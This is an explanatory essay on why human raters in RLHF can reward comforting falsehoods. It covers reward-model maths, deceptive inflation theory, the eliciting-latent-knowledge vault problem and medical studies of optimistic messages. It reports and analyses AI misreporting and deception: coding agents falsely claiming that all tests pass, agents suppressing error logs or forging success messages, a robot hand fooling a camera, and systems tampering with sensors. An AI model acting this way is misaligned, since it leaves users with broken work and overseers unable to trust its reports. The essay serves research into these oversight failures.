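# Why human raters reward comforting falsehoods they cannot verify in AI outputs

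## How ratings train a model, and how a comforting falsehood can win

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgements of which answer is better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company shows people two or more answers to the same request, records which one they choose, and adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like it. The people who make these judgements are called raters, and they may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users. The method works well when raters can tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good. When they cannot, they may prefer a false answer that describes a good outcome to a true answer that describes a bad one, and training then pushes the assistant towards reassurance.

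Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a program. Two attempts both leave two of the program's tests failing. One ends with the report "Fixed, all tests pass," and the other with "Two tests fail and I could not fix them." A rater reads both reports but cannot run the tests. If the rater believes both, it is sensible to pick the first, since it describes a finished repair. The choice then enters the training data as a preference for the false report.

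In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent said its database fix would stop errors about missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it should have run.

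The false claims also tend to overstate success. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents conceded were false after users challenged them, and 69% overstated success. That figure may exaggerate the tendency, because users are more likely to notice a false claim of success than a false claim of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents, provides a smaller count that does not depend on users' complaints. All nine unsupported final reports asserted completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Neither count shows that ratings caused the tendency, because an agent that never checks its work might simply assume success.

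### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses these comparisons, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

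*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters judged answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked all four to nine answers to the same request. Each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so nine answers yield up to 36.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule:

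P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding ten to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, and no particular score stands for "true" or "acceptable".

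The reward model learns to score answers from raters' recorded choices. For each choice, the developer computes −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer), then adjusts the model to reduce the average. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the comparison contributes 0.13. If it trails by 2, the comparison contributes 2.13 and the correction is much stronger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and notes that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater used to choose. The formula has no separate term for truth, so if raters favor cheerful reports, a reward model that scores cheerful reports highly has fitted its data correctly.

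Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers most commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". A rater who wavered then counts as much as one who was certain. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

In the last step, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler procedure, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats both as forms of optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the process favours high scores. More pressure can enlarge a small bias in the ratings.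 Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on raters' choices, but they start from the same preference data.

RLHF is now only one part of training. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards that a program can verify, for instance by running tests. An agent can't fool that program by falsely claiming that all tests pass. But the program grades the code, and what the agent says about the code may go ungraded. Yang and colleagues observe that faithful self-reporting is harder to measure than working code.

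### Who the raters are and what they are asked

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI still uses human trainers to judge answers. The workforce now includes many people with professional training. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) lists corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

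*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one such worker, whom it calls Katya. She worked through Mercor, a data company that says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. One of her tasks was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. A rater can judge both by reading the conversation, without knowing whether the chatbot's statements were true.

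Ordinary users supply ratings too, by clicking a thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers. Other AI models now produce some of the comparisons. Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data behind the latest models, and he calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process.

The InstructGPT instructions are an exception, since OpenAI published them. Raters were told to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, with "truthful" meaning accurate and not misleading. In borderline cases, they were to consider which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" helping with the task. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. For the final evaluations, the same raters used the published version, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually came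 before helpfulness. This was in 2022, and current instructions may well differ. Still, a rater who was following the earlier rule and couldn't run the tests would have had little reason to mark down the agent that said it had finished.

It is often unclear what kind of judgement a rater is supposed to give. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide because they represent the public. A rater whose only instructions are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell which role to play. A vote for the false report is a mistake if the rating is meant as evidence about whether the tests pass, but it may be quite accurate if the rating only records which report the rater would rather receive.

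Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing preference data, reports that human raters may lack expertise in some kinds of mathematics and programming, and that some pairs were hard for non-specialists to decide. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether many ratings express a settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of requests. Because their data concern harm, they cannot show that raters prefer comfort, but they do show that a verdict can depend heavily on which raters are included.

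### What counts as a comforting falsehood

A comforting falsehood is a false statement that describes the world, the user or the AI's own work as better than it is. Examples include saying "All tests pass" when two tests fail, or telling a novelist that a weak chapter is ready for publishers.

Comforting falsehoods overlap with sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users when they need correcting. Shapira and colleagues study a narrow version, in which the model endorses a false position that the user has stated or implied. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies the word more broadly, to any seeking of human approval in unwanted ways. On the narrow definition, the false test report is not sycophantic, because the user who asked for the repair never said that it had worked. If the user had written "I think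 that's fixed now", a false confirmation would have been both sycophancy and a comforting falsehood. Sycophancy can also offer no comfort, as when an assistant agrees with someone who is wrongly convinced that a harmless mole is cancer. Evidence that raters like agreement therefore does not necessarily show that they like good news.

Honest error differs from both in its cause. For example, an agent may report that all tests pass because its test command silently skipped two of them. Shapira and colleagues exclude such "competency failures" from sycophancy because they occur even when the user has signalled no opinion. A rater who cannot check the false but comforting report will still reward it. Over many answers, however, ordinary ignorance should produce some false alarms as well as false comfort. The lopsided count in *AgentSWE* therefore hints at more than ignorance, although it covers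 only nine cases.

Reassurance can also be warranted, as when an assistant says the tests pass and they do. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is brusque, and the other calls the panic normal and suggests a single practice run. The warm reply is better without saying anything false. A developer who trained an assistant to avoid everything pleasant would lose such answers along with the falsehoods.

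### A small model of the choice

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. The comfort premium, c, is the extra score an answer gets for describing a pleasant outcome, with truthfulness held constant. The detection rate, d, is the share of raters who notice that the false answer is false. The penalty, k, is the score an answer loses when a rater notices it is false.

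Take a false "all tests pass" against a true "two tests fail", equal in every other respect. To raters who notice nothing, the false report leads by c, so by the Bradley–Terry rule they choose it with probability σ(c). To those who notice, its lead is c − k. Weighting the two groups by their size gives:

P(falsehood wins) = (1 − d) · σ(c) + d · σ(c − k)

With c = 0.4 and k = 2, raters who notice nothing choose the falsehood 60% of the time, and raters who notice choose it 17% of the time. If one rater in ten notices, the falsehood wins 56% of comparisons. If half of them notice, it wins 38%. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 23%. The same arithmetic with a smaller and a larger premium, keeping k at 2, gives:

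| Comfort premium c | Falsehood wins at d = 10% | Falsehood wins at d = 50% | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 68% | 50% | 50% |

Harsher punishment has a limited effect because raters cannot penalise a lie they do not notice. At c = 0.4, even if raters who notice the lie always reject it (an infinite k), the falsehood still wins 54% of the time when only one rater in ten notices, and the break-even detection rate falls only to about 16%.

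Most raters who vote for the false report would never know it was false. Even if it gets only 56% of the votes, a reward model that fits these choices exactly will score it about 0.22 above the true one, and the last step of RLHF then pushes the assistant towards the higher score. If its share is 38%, the true report scores about 0.48 higher, so training pushes the assistant towards the truth.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a rater's chance of noticing a falsehood doesn't depend on how comforting it is. People may check good news less carefully, in which case d would fall as c rises. The model also ignores raters who have learned to distrust claims of success. And c combines the credit that any sensible person gives to work that seems finished with the pleasure of hearing that all is well.

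Much of the disagreement about comforting falsehoods is about the size of these quantities. One view is that d is low because the real outcome is hidden, so raters reasonably reward the outcome that the answer describes. Another is that c is high because people like good news for its own sake and rate it higher even when no finished work is at stake. The sceptical view is that c is too small to matter in most real preference data. In the table above, with a premium of 0.1, the truth comes out ahead once about one rater in sixteen notices the lie.

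## The view that raters reward the described outcome because the real one is hidden

A rater who wants only the truth can still reward a false report if the report is all they can see. Consider again the rater choosing between "all tests pass" and "two tests fail" without running the tests. Suppose they value a working program at 10, an admitted failure at 0 and a concealed failure at −5, and believe that claims of success are true 70% of the time. The claim that all tests pass then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, compared with 0 for the admission, so they choose it. They would prefer the admission only if they believed that more than two thirds of such claims were false.

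On this view, the comfort premium can arise even if raters have no fondness for good news. The premium reflects how much they value a finished repair, reduced by their doubt that it was done. Raters give it to false reports too because they cannot tell them from true ones.

### The robot hand and the guarded diamond

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case that involved video rather than text. Researchers trained simulated robots by showing people two clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was meant to pick things up, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

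The case is small, but it leaves unusually few other explanations, because nobody flattered the raters and a video of a robot hand offers little comfort. The raters wanted the hand to grasp an object and rewarded what looked like a grasp. The fix changed only what they could see and left their preferences as they were.

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, extended the worry to much more capable systems. A financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make money might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the scheme collapses. Models that pursue approval single-mindedly might also hide bad news or tamper with the sensors that people rely on. Raters who found out later would rate such behaviour poorly, but Cotra thinks it very unclear whether that would make the model honest or better at hiding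 what it did. Cotra compares the raters to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it. The child can choose the applicant whose strategy makes the most sense to them, but cannot tell which strategies are good.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this into a research problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defences. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the forecast video instead, and the system searches for plans whose videos they like. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera go on showing a diamond after a theft, scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

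The predictor's calculations must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict the misleading video. One could therefore train a second component, a reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" But people can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has worked out, in human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If someone has stolen the diamond and fooled the camera, the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes".

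Raters' mistakes favour the simulator. If they label a stolen diamond as safe, the translator gets that training example wrong and the simulator gets it right, since the labels record what people believed. If the labels are flawless, the two reporters score equally well, and it is unclear which one training would produce. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help but doubt that extra sensors would be enough against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

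Breaking the tie is hard. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. But a reporter could satisfy that rule by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that correct feedback can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly, but a rater who cannot see into the vault cannot give correct feedback.

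Cotra reports an optimistic reply. If developers reward honest answers wherever people can check, the model may also answer honestly where people are confused, because plain honesty may be the easiest policy for training to find. The vault argument doesn't refute this, since it shows only that a dishonest reporter can get good ratings, not how often training would produce one.

### What training maximises instead of the truth

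Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, supplied the mathematics. An agent acts, and some sequence of events s follows. The true return, G(s), is the total value of those events to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability they give to each sequence s′ that might have happened. Their estimate of the value is the observation return:

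G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

The rater considers everything that could have happened given what they saw, and averages the values, weighting each by how likely it seems. They then choose between two observations by the Bradley–Terry rule, with these averages as the scores. This rater cares only about G, but a developer who fits a reward model as though the rater had seen everything will recover G_obs, up to an added constant that makes no difference.

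The last step of RLHF searches for a policy, a rule for how the agent acts in each situation. J(π) is the average true return of policy π, and J_obs(π) is its average observation return. The developer wants the policy with the highest J, but RLHF selects the one with the highest J_obs.

Lang and colleagues split the rater's error in two:

Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

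A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, meaning that raters overestimate it more and it scores better in training. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, meaning that raters underestimate it less but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week to meet an adviser. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. Going through the work for the full hour would leave the adviser better informed but the project worse off. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

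Their Theorem 4.5 covers the case where the policy that RLHF selects is not truly the best one. Compared with a truly best policy that RLHF passes over, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives:

average E⁺(π) − average E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

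The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the right-hand side is larger for the selected policy. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which can happen only if overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the extra error in the selected policy's favour must be at least as large as the true value it gives up.

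The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. It also assumes that the rater's belief stays the same whichever policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues argue that the same problems affect methods that skip the reward model. The theorem describes the kind of failure to expect if RLHF picks the wrong policy, but does not show that RLHF will pick the wrong one.

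### When hiding an error message pays

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to install a graphics-card driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on Nvidia cards. The rater sees only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points. The agent can run the installation with a command that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses 5 + r points, where r is how much the rater minds the concealment.

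A successful installation shows up in the log either way. The difficulty is a log that confirms the driver and then goes quiet. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − r. Call the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure their suspicion, h. They value the quiet log at:

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

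A visible failure gets −4, so the agent gains by hiding the error whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is above −4, that is, when h is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the agent gains unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure. If r is 5, which makes a hidden failure twice as bad as an open one, the threshold is 50%.

The next table compares three policies when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and r is 1. All three install the driver first.

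| Policy | True value | Apparent value at h = 10% | At h = 50% | At h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors. But if the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that errors are being hidden, the policy that hides them looks better by one point, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and judges the open one correctly. When the rater's suspicion rises to 90%, RLHF selects the open policy instead.

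The agent in this example never says anything false, so deceptive inflation is a wider category than comforting falsehood. The agent removes the bad news and leaves the rater to guess what happened, which the rater would not have to do if they could count on seeing every error.

### Why suspicion is not a cure

The table might suggest that raters only need to be more suspicious. That advice fails once the installation is unlikely to work. With a 10% chance of success and r still at 1, the best policy is to install the driver and stop:

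| Policy | True value | Apparent value at h = 10% | At h = 50% | At h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | 1.5 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

RLHF never selects the agent that stops, however suspicious the rater is. That agent always leaves the ambiguous quiet log, whereas an agent that tries CUDA and hides errors leaves one only when the attempt fails, and sometimes visibly succeeds. Suspicion of quiet logs therefore hurts the honest policy of stopping more. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects overjustification, in which the agent attempts a hopeless installation in full view, which proves that it has hidden nothing. This policy loses 3.5 points against the best one, compared with 4.4 for the policy it replaces.

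A second example reverses the ambiguity. The agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default settings log only errors, so a quiet log may now mean success. Success adds 5 to the payoff and failure subtracts 1. The agent can request a detailed log that proves success, but the rater would rather not read it, so this subtracts r. With even odds of success and r at 1, the quiet installation is best. If the rater thinks a quiet log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, RLHF selects an agent that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, RLHF selects the detailed log, so no level of trust leads to the quiet installation.

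Lang and colleagues show that raters sometimes cannot avoid this by choosing more cleverly. In another of their examples, two outcomes look identical, and the best action aims for the better one but occasionally produces a third outcome that looks different. Training does not select this action, whichever appearance the ratings favour. If they favour the shared appearance, training selects the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If they favour the third outcome, training selects an action that aims for that outcome.

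A rater who discounts every plain-language claim such as "all tests pass" also discounts the true ones. An agent that has really fixed the program then gains by putting effort into proving it, perhaps with unwanted pages of test output.

### Messages about wealth, safety and other things to come

In the installation example, the agent can suppress a message but cannot forge one. Lang and colleagues mention a harder case, in which an AI system manages someone's assets and falsely tells them the assets are growing. They exclude it by assuming that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions.

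Suppose the agent in this example can also write "CUDA installed" after a failure, with the same penalty r for the deception, and the rater believes that a fraction t of such messages are true. The rater then values the forged message at 11t + (−4 − r)(1 − t) and an open failure at −4, and so prefers the forged message whenever t is above r/(15 + r). With r at 1, this threshold is about 6%, so the rater would have to disbelieve nearly every success message to prefer an open failure. The threshold is so low because a forged success gets credit for the full value of the finished job if the rater believes it, while hiding an error only suggests that nothing went wrong. A portfolio manager who controls the account statements can forge success in the same way.

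*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with outcomes that lie in the future. A rater who judges advice at the end of a conversation is scoring a prediction of how things will turn out, and the conversation has just shaped that prediction. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying one without the feature is worth −1, and buying one with it is worth up to 1. If the assistant honestly says that none qualifies, the customer expects 0. If it claims that option A has 8K, a customer who thinks the claim more likely true than false can expect more than 0, but gets −1 after buying it. The paper calls exaggerating the good and playing down the bad "positive illusion", and the example shows that the incentive to do this exists before any training.

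A plan that an assistant calls safe is even harder to rate. The customer could have checked the television's specifications, but no document records whether an untried plan will work. Waiting to see what happens helps only partly, because if a plan has a one in five chance of failing, an unqualified assurance that it is safe will still seem right to about four out of five raters.

### How much the account explains

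Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows exactly what policy the agent follows, understands how the world works and reasons perfectly about probabilities. In the 50% installation example, a rater who knows that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors will read a quiet log as a certain failure, worth −5. The agent's average score is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, which is its true value. If the rater knows instead that the agent always stops after the driver, the rater correctly scores the same quiet log as 1.

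Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and they surely are. Even so, the result shows that hidden outcomes cause trouble only when raters also don't know how the agent usually behaves. Raters who use an assistant every day may learn how often its claims of success are true, which would partly solve the problem. The reward model, however, reflects how much raters trusted the assistant when they made their choices, even if training has since made the assistant less trustworthy.

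The theory also idealises the rater in assuming that they compute a probability for every possible sequence of events behind a log file, which nobody does. Lang and colleagues regard their assumptions as generous and expect real raters to do at least as badly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about a few features that the rater cares about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. This approach also covers raters who see everything and still cannot judge it, such as someone who can read a whole mathematical proof but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct. That extension is important for chatbots, because the rater can usually see the whole answer but has trouble knowing whether to believe it.

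We can't tell from the theory how large the gap is in practice. With a 50% chance of success and r at 1, the hiding policy loses half a point out of 3.5. At r = 0 it loses nothing, and above 83% suspicion RLHF never selects it. Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on the choices of a simulated rater, and the agents switched behaviour where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This is a good check on the algebra, but measuring how suspicious real raters are, or how often they are wrong, requires experiments on people.

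The account can also be tested on questions of fact that the AI's answer cannot change. A rater who wants only good outcomes has reason to reward a claimed success when the AI's work brings it about, but not when two answers describe the same fixed fact. If one answer calls a mole harmless and the other calls it suspicious, the rater should pick the answer they think more likely to be true. That may well be the reassuring one, because most moles are harmless. But if raters still prefer reassurance when the two answers seem equally likely, hidden outcomes cannot be the reason.

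## The view that people reward good news for its own sake

People often think worse of someone who brings them bad news, even when they know the news is true and the messenger didn't cause it. If raters treat AI answers this way, they will score an answer higher for describing a pleasant outcome, regardless of how likely that outcome is. A rater who knew that a mole was suspicious could still mark an answer down for calling it suspicious. Giving raters better evidence would then help less than the hidden-outcome account predicts, because ignorance would be only part of the problem.

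Most of the research behind this view concerns human messengers, such as nurses, doctors and players in money games, so applying it to AI ratings requires some care. Its advantage is that participants in some of the experiments know the facts for certain.

### Disliking an innocent messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people judge those who bring bad news. In the first, as described in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no control over the number.

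A bad mood after losing probably doesn't explain the dislike, since it should have made people dislike everyone in the room. In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses, one who gave them the result of a skin biopsy and one who scheduled their next visit. When the result was cancer, they liked only the nurse who delivered it less. John and colleagues also found that this dislike was distinct from people's reaction to information they disagree with. Raters could therefore mark down an AI assistant for bad news even when the user has stated no opinion, a case that narrow definitions of sycophancy leave out.

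John and colleagues think people's dislike of the messenger comes partly from a wish to make sense of chance events. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected and when the researchers had heightened participants' wish for an explanation. In one scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay. Participants rated the employee particularly low if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot. In another experiment, people could win 50 cents by correctly predicting whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think the researcher who told them had hoped they would be wrong.

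So the low ratings may come from a false belief about the messenger's motives rather than directly from displeasure at the news. Consistent with this, participants disliked the messenger less once they learned that the messenger meant well. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, a blog post about the experiments, describes a version in which the person drawing the number would also win money if the participant won. That reduced the dislike, but an apology or expression of empathy was not enough. Whether the cause is the false belief or the displeasure affects which remedies might work, but it makes less difference to a reward model, which would learn to score bad news lower in either case.

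Likeability also differs from what AI raters usually judge. The closest result is that participants in one of the eleven experiments rated bearers of bad news as less competent, which is thin support. And a coding agent that reports two failing tests is responsible for the failure, so a rater can reasonably hold it against the agent. The lottery is a better guide to answers about facts that the assistant did not cause, such as a diagnosis or the likely outcome of a lawsuit.

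### Doctors who offer more hope

Each participant in the lottery heard only one result, but AI raters usually see two answers and choose between them. A trial with cancer patients came closer to that. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, a doctor spoke to the same patient, who had already had several courses of chemotherapy and was too unwell to be a good candidate for more. One doctor explained that there were no further treatment options. The other added vague information about possible future treatments, including the chance of more treatment if the patient grew stronger.

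Each doctor made five empathetic statements and used the same body language. Two actors played the doctors, and each recorded both scripts so the researchers could check whether patients were responding to the actor or the message. After each video, patients rated the doctor on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring. The total ran from 0 to 50, with lower scores meaning more compassion.

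| Measure | More optimistic doctor | Less optimistic doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Median compassion score, first video only | 19 | 26 |
| Median compassion score, both videos | 15 | 23 |
| Patients who rated the doctor trustworthy | 63 | 39 |
| Patients who rated the doctor able | 73 | 50 |
| Patients who preferred this doctor | 57 | 22 |

The other 21 patients had no preference. Before the videos, the patients as a group had shown no significant preference for optimistic over realistic messages.

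Of the 79 patients who chose, 72% chose the optimistic doctor. If AI raters who noticed nothing wrong behaved the same way, the Bradley–Terry rule would put the comfort premium at about 0.95. In the earlier model, with a penalty of 2 for a lie that raters notice, nearly half the raters would have to notice the lie before the truth did as well as the lie. Splitting the undecided patients evenly lowers the premium to about 0.7. These figures are illustrative conversions from patients' judgments of doctors, and they probably apply more to medical advice than to test reports.

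The order of the videos affected patients' ratings about as much as the prognosis did. Patients gave the first doctor they saw a median score of 23 and the second a median of 14. Tanco and colleagues randomised the order, so it cannot explain the advantage of the optimistic message, but its effect shows that ratings of this kind can easily change for reasons unrelated to what the doctor said.

Viewers could not see the outcome, which could explain part of the result. A viewer who thought that more treatment might be possible had reason to prefer the doctor who mentioned it and to consider that doctor more able. Equal numbers of empathetic statements do not rule this out. The trial therefore shows that hopeful content earns better ratings, but not how much of the credit came from pleasure and how much from a belief that the hope was justified.

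In a follow-up trial that removed some of that uncertainty, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions* (2017), Tanco, Azhar and colleagues had 128 patients with advanced cancer watch an optimistic or a less optimistic doctor and then read that things had turned out badly. Compassion scores did not change significantly for either doctor, so the optimistic doctor kept any credit for kindness gained by giving false hope. But patients became less willing to choose the optimistic doctor for themselves or their families.

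The less optimistic doctor's warning had proved correct, but patients' overall impression of that doctor still fell by 1.17 points, compared with 0.79 for the optimistic one. Ratings of professionalism fell for both. If patients had been scoring the doctors mainly on accuracy, the doctor who gave the warning should have gained. As in the lottery result, a bad outcome seems to have counted against whoever was associated with it.

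### Ratings of real consultations

Actors on video may provoke stronger reactions than a patient's own doctor. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024) collected patients' ratings after 186 real oncology consultations at a Swedish university hospital for *The influence of "bad news" and "neutral/good news" on patients' perception*. Doctors recorded what each consultation had covered, and 31 counted as bad news, for instance because the cancer had returned. Patients filled in a ten-question form at home about the doctor's empathy. Total scores range from 10 to 50, and higher scores mean more empathy.

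Patients' median score was 44 out of 50 after bad news and 48 after neutral or good news. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and Tranberg and colleagues describe the effect as small. The gap was clearer on questions about listening and compassion than on questions about explaining and planning, where it was not significant. Many patients gave scores close to the maximum, which left little room for good news to raise them.

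This study had real stakes but no random assignment. Prostate cancer patients made up 39% of the neutral or good news group but only 3% of the bad news group, which also included a much higher share of women. The doctors may also have behaved differently. Tranberg and colleagues suggest that a doctor with something terrible to say may concentrate on the message and pay less attention to the patient, in which case the lower score would be accurate. A shortage of time probably doesn't explain the lower score, since the bad news consultations had a median length of 45 minutes, compared with 30 for the others. An earlier study, in which the doctors knew their patients well, found no difference in ratings.

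Both oncology studies found an effect in the same direction, but it was weaker in real consultations than in the video trial. Familiarity with the doctor could be one reason, though most of the Swedish patients did not know their doctor either. Another possible reason is that patients in the video trial judged two doctors one right after the other, which made the difference between the messages easy to notice. If so, ratings of a single AI answer might resemble the Swedish results, while side-by-side comparisons might show an effect closer to that of the video trial.

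Tanco and colleagues cite a larger survey of 1,193 patients with advanced cancer. In that survey, 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not know that chemotherapy was unlikely to cure them. Patients who understood their prognosis less well rated their doctors' communication higher. Doctors may have earned those ratings by giving false comfort, but patients who liked their doctors may also have heard more hope than the doctors offered.

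### When people forgive a lie

None of these studies asked people to choose between a pleasant statement they knew to be false and an unpleasant one they knew to be true. The lottery results were all true, the optimistic doctor was vague, and the Swedish patients had different illnesses and received different news. The findings therefore support a comfort premium above zero, but they do not show that people stop caring about truth once they notice a lie. That depends on the penalty k, a separate quantity in the model.

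Research on prosocial lies, which people tell to benefit someone else, is also relevant to that penalty. Lupoli and colleagues (2017) note that people most often name honesty as their most important moral value, yet report telling several lies a day on average, many of them meant to help others. The cancer research shows a similar tension. Patients in a study cited by Tranberg and colleagues counted vague promises among the worst things a doctor can do, but the patients in Houston preferred the doctor who made one.

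Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial Lies*, argued that earlier research had confused deception with selfishness. When people distrust a liar, they may be reacting to the selfish motive. The researchers tested this with a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to pass to another with no guarantee of getting any back. Players passed more money to someone who had told an altruistic lie. A later experiment varied intentions and deception separately, and intentions mattered far more for this kind of trust.

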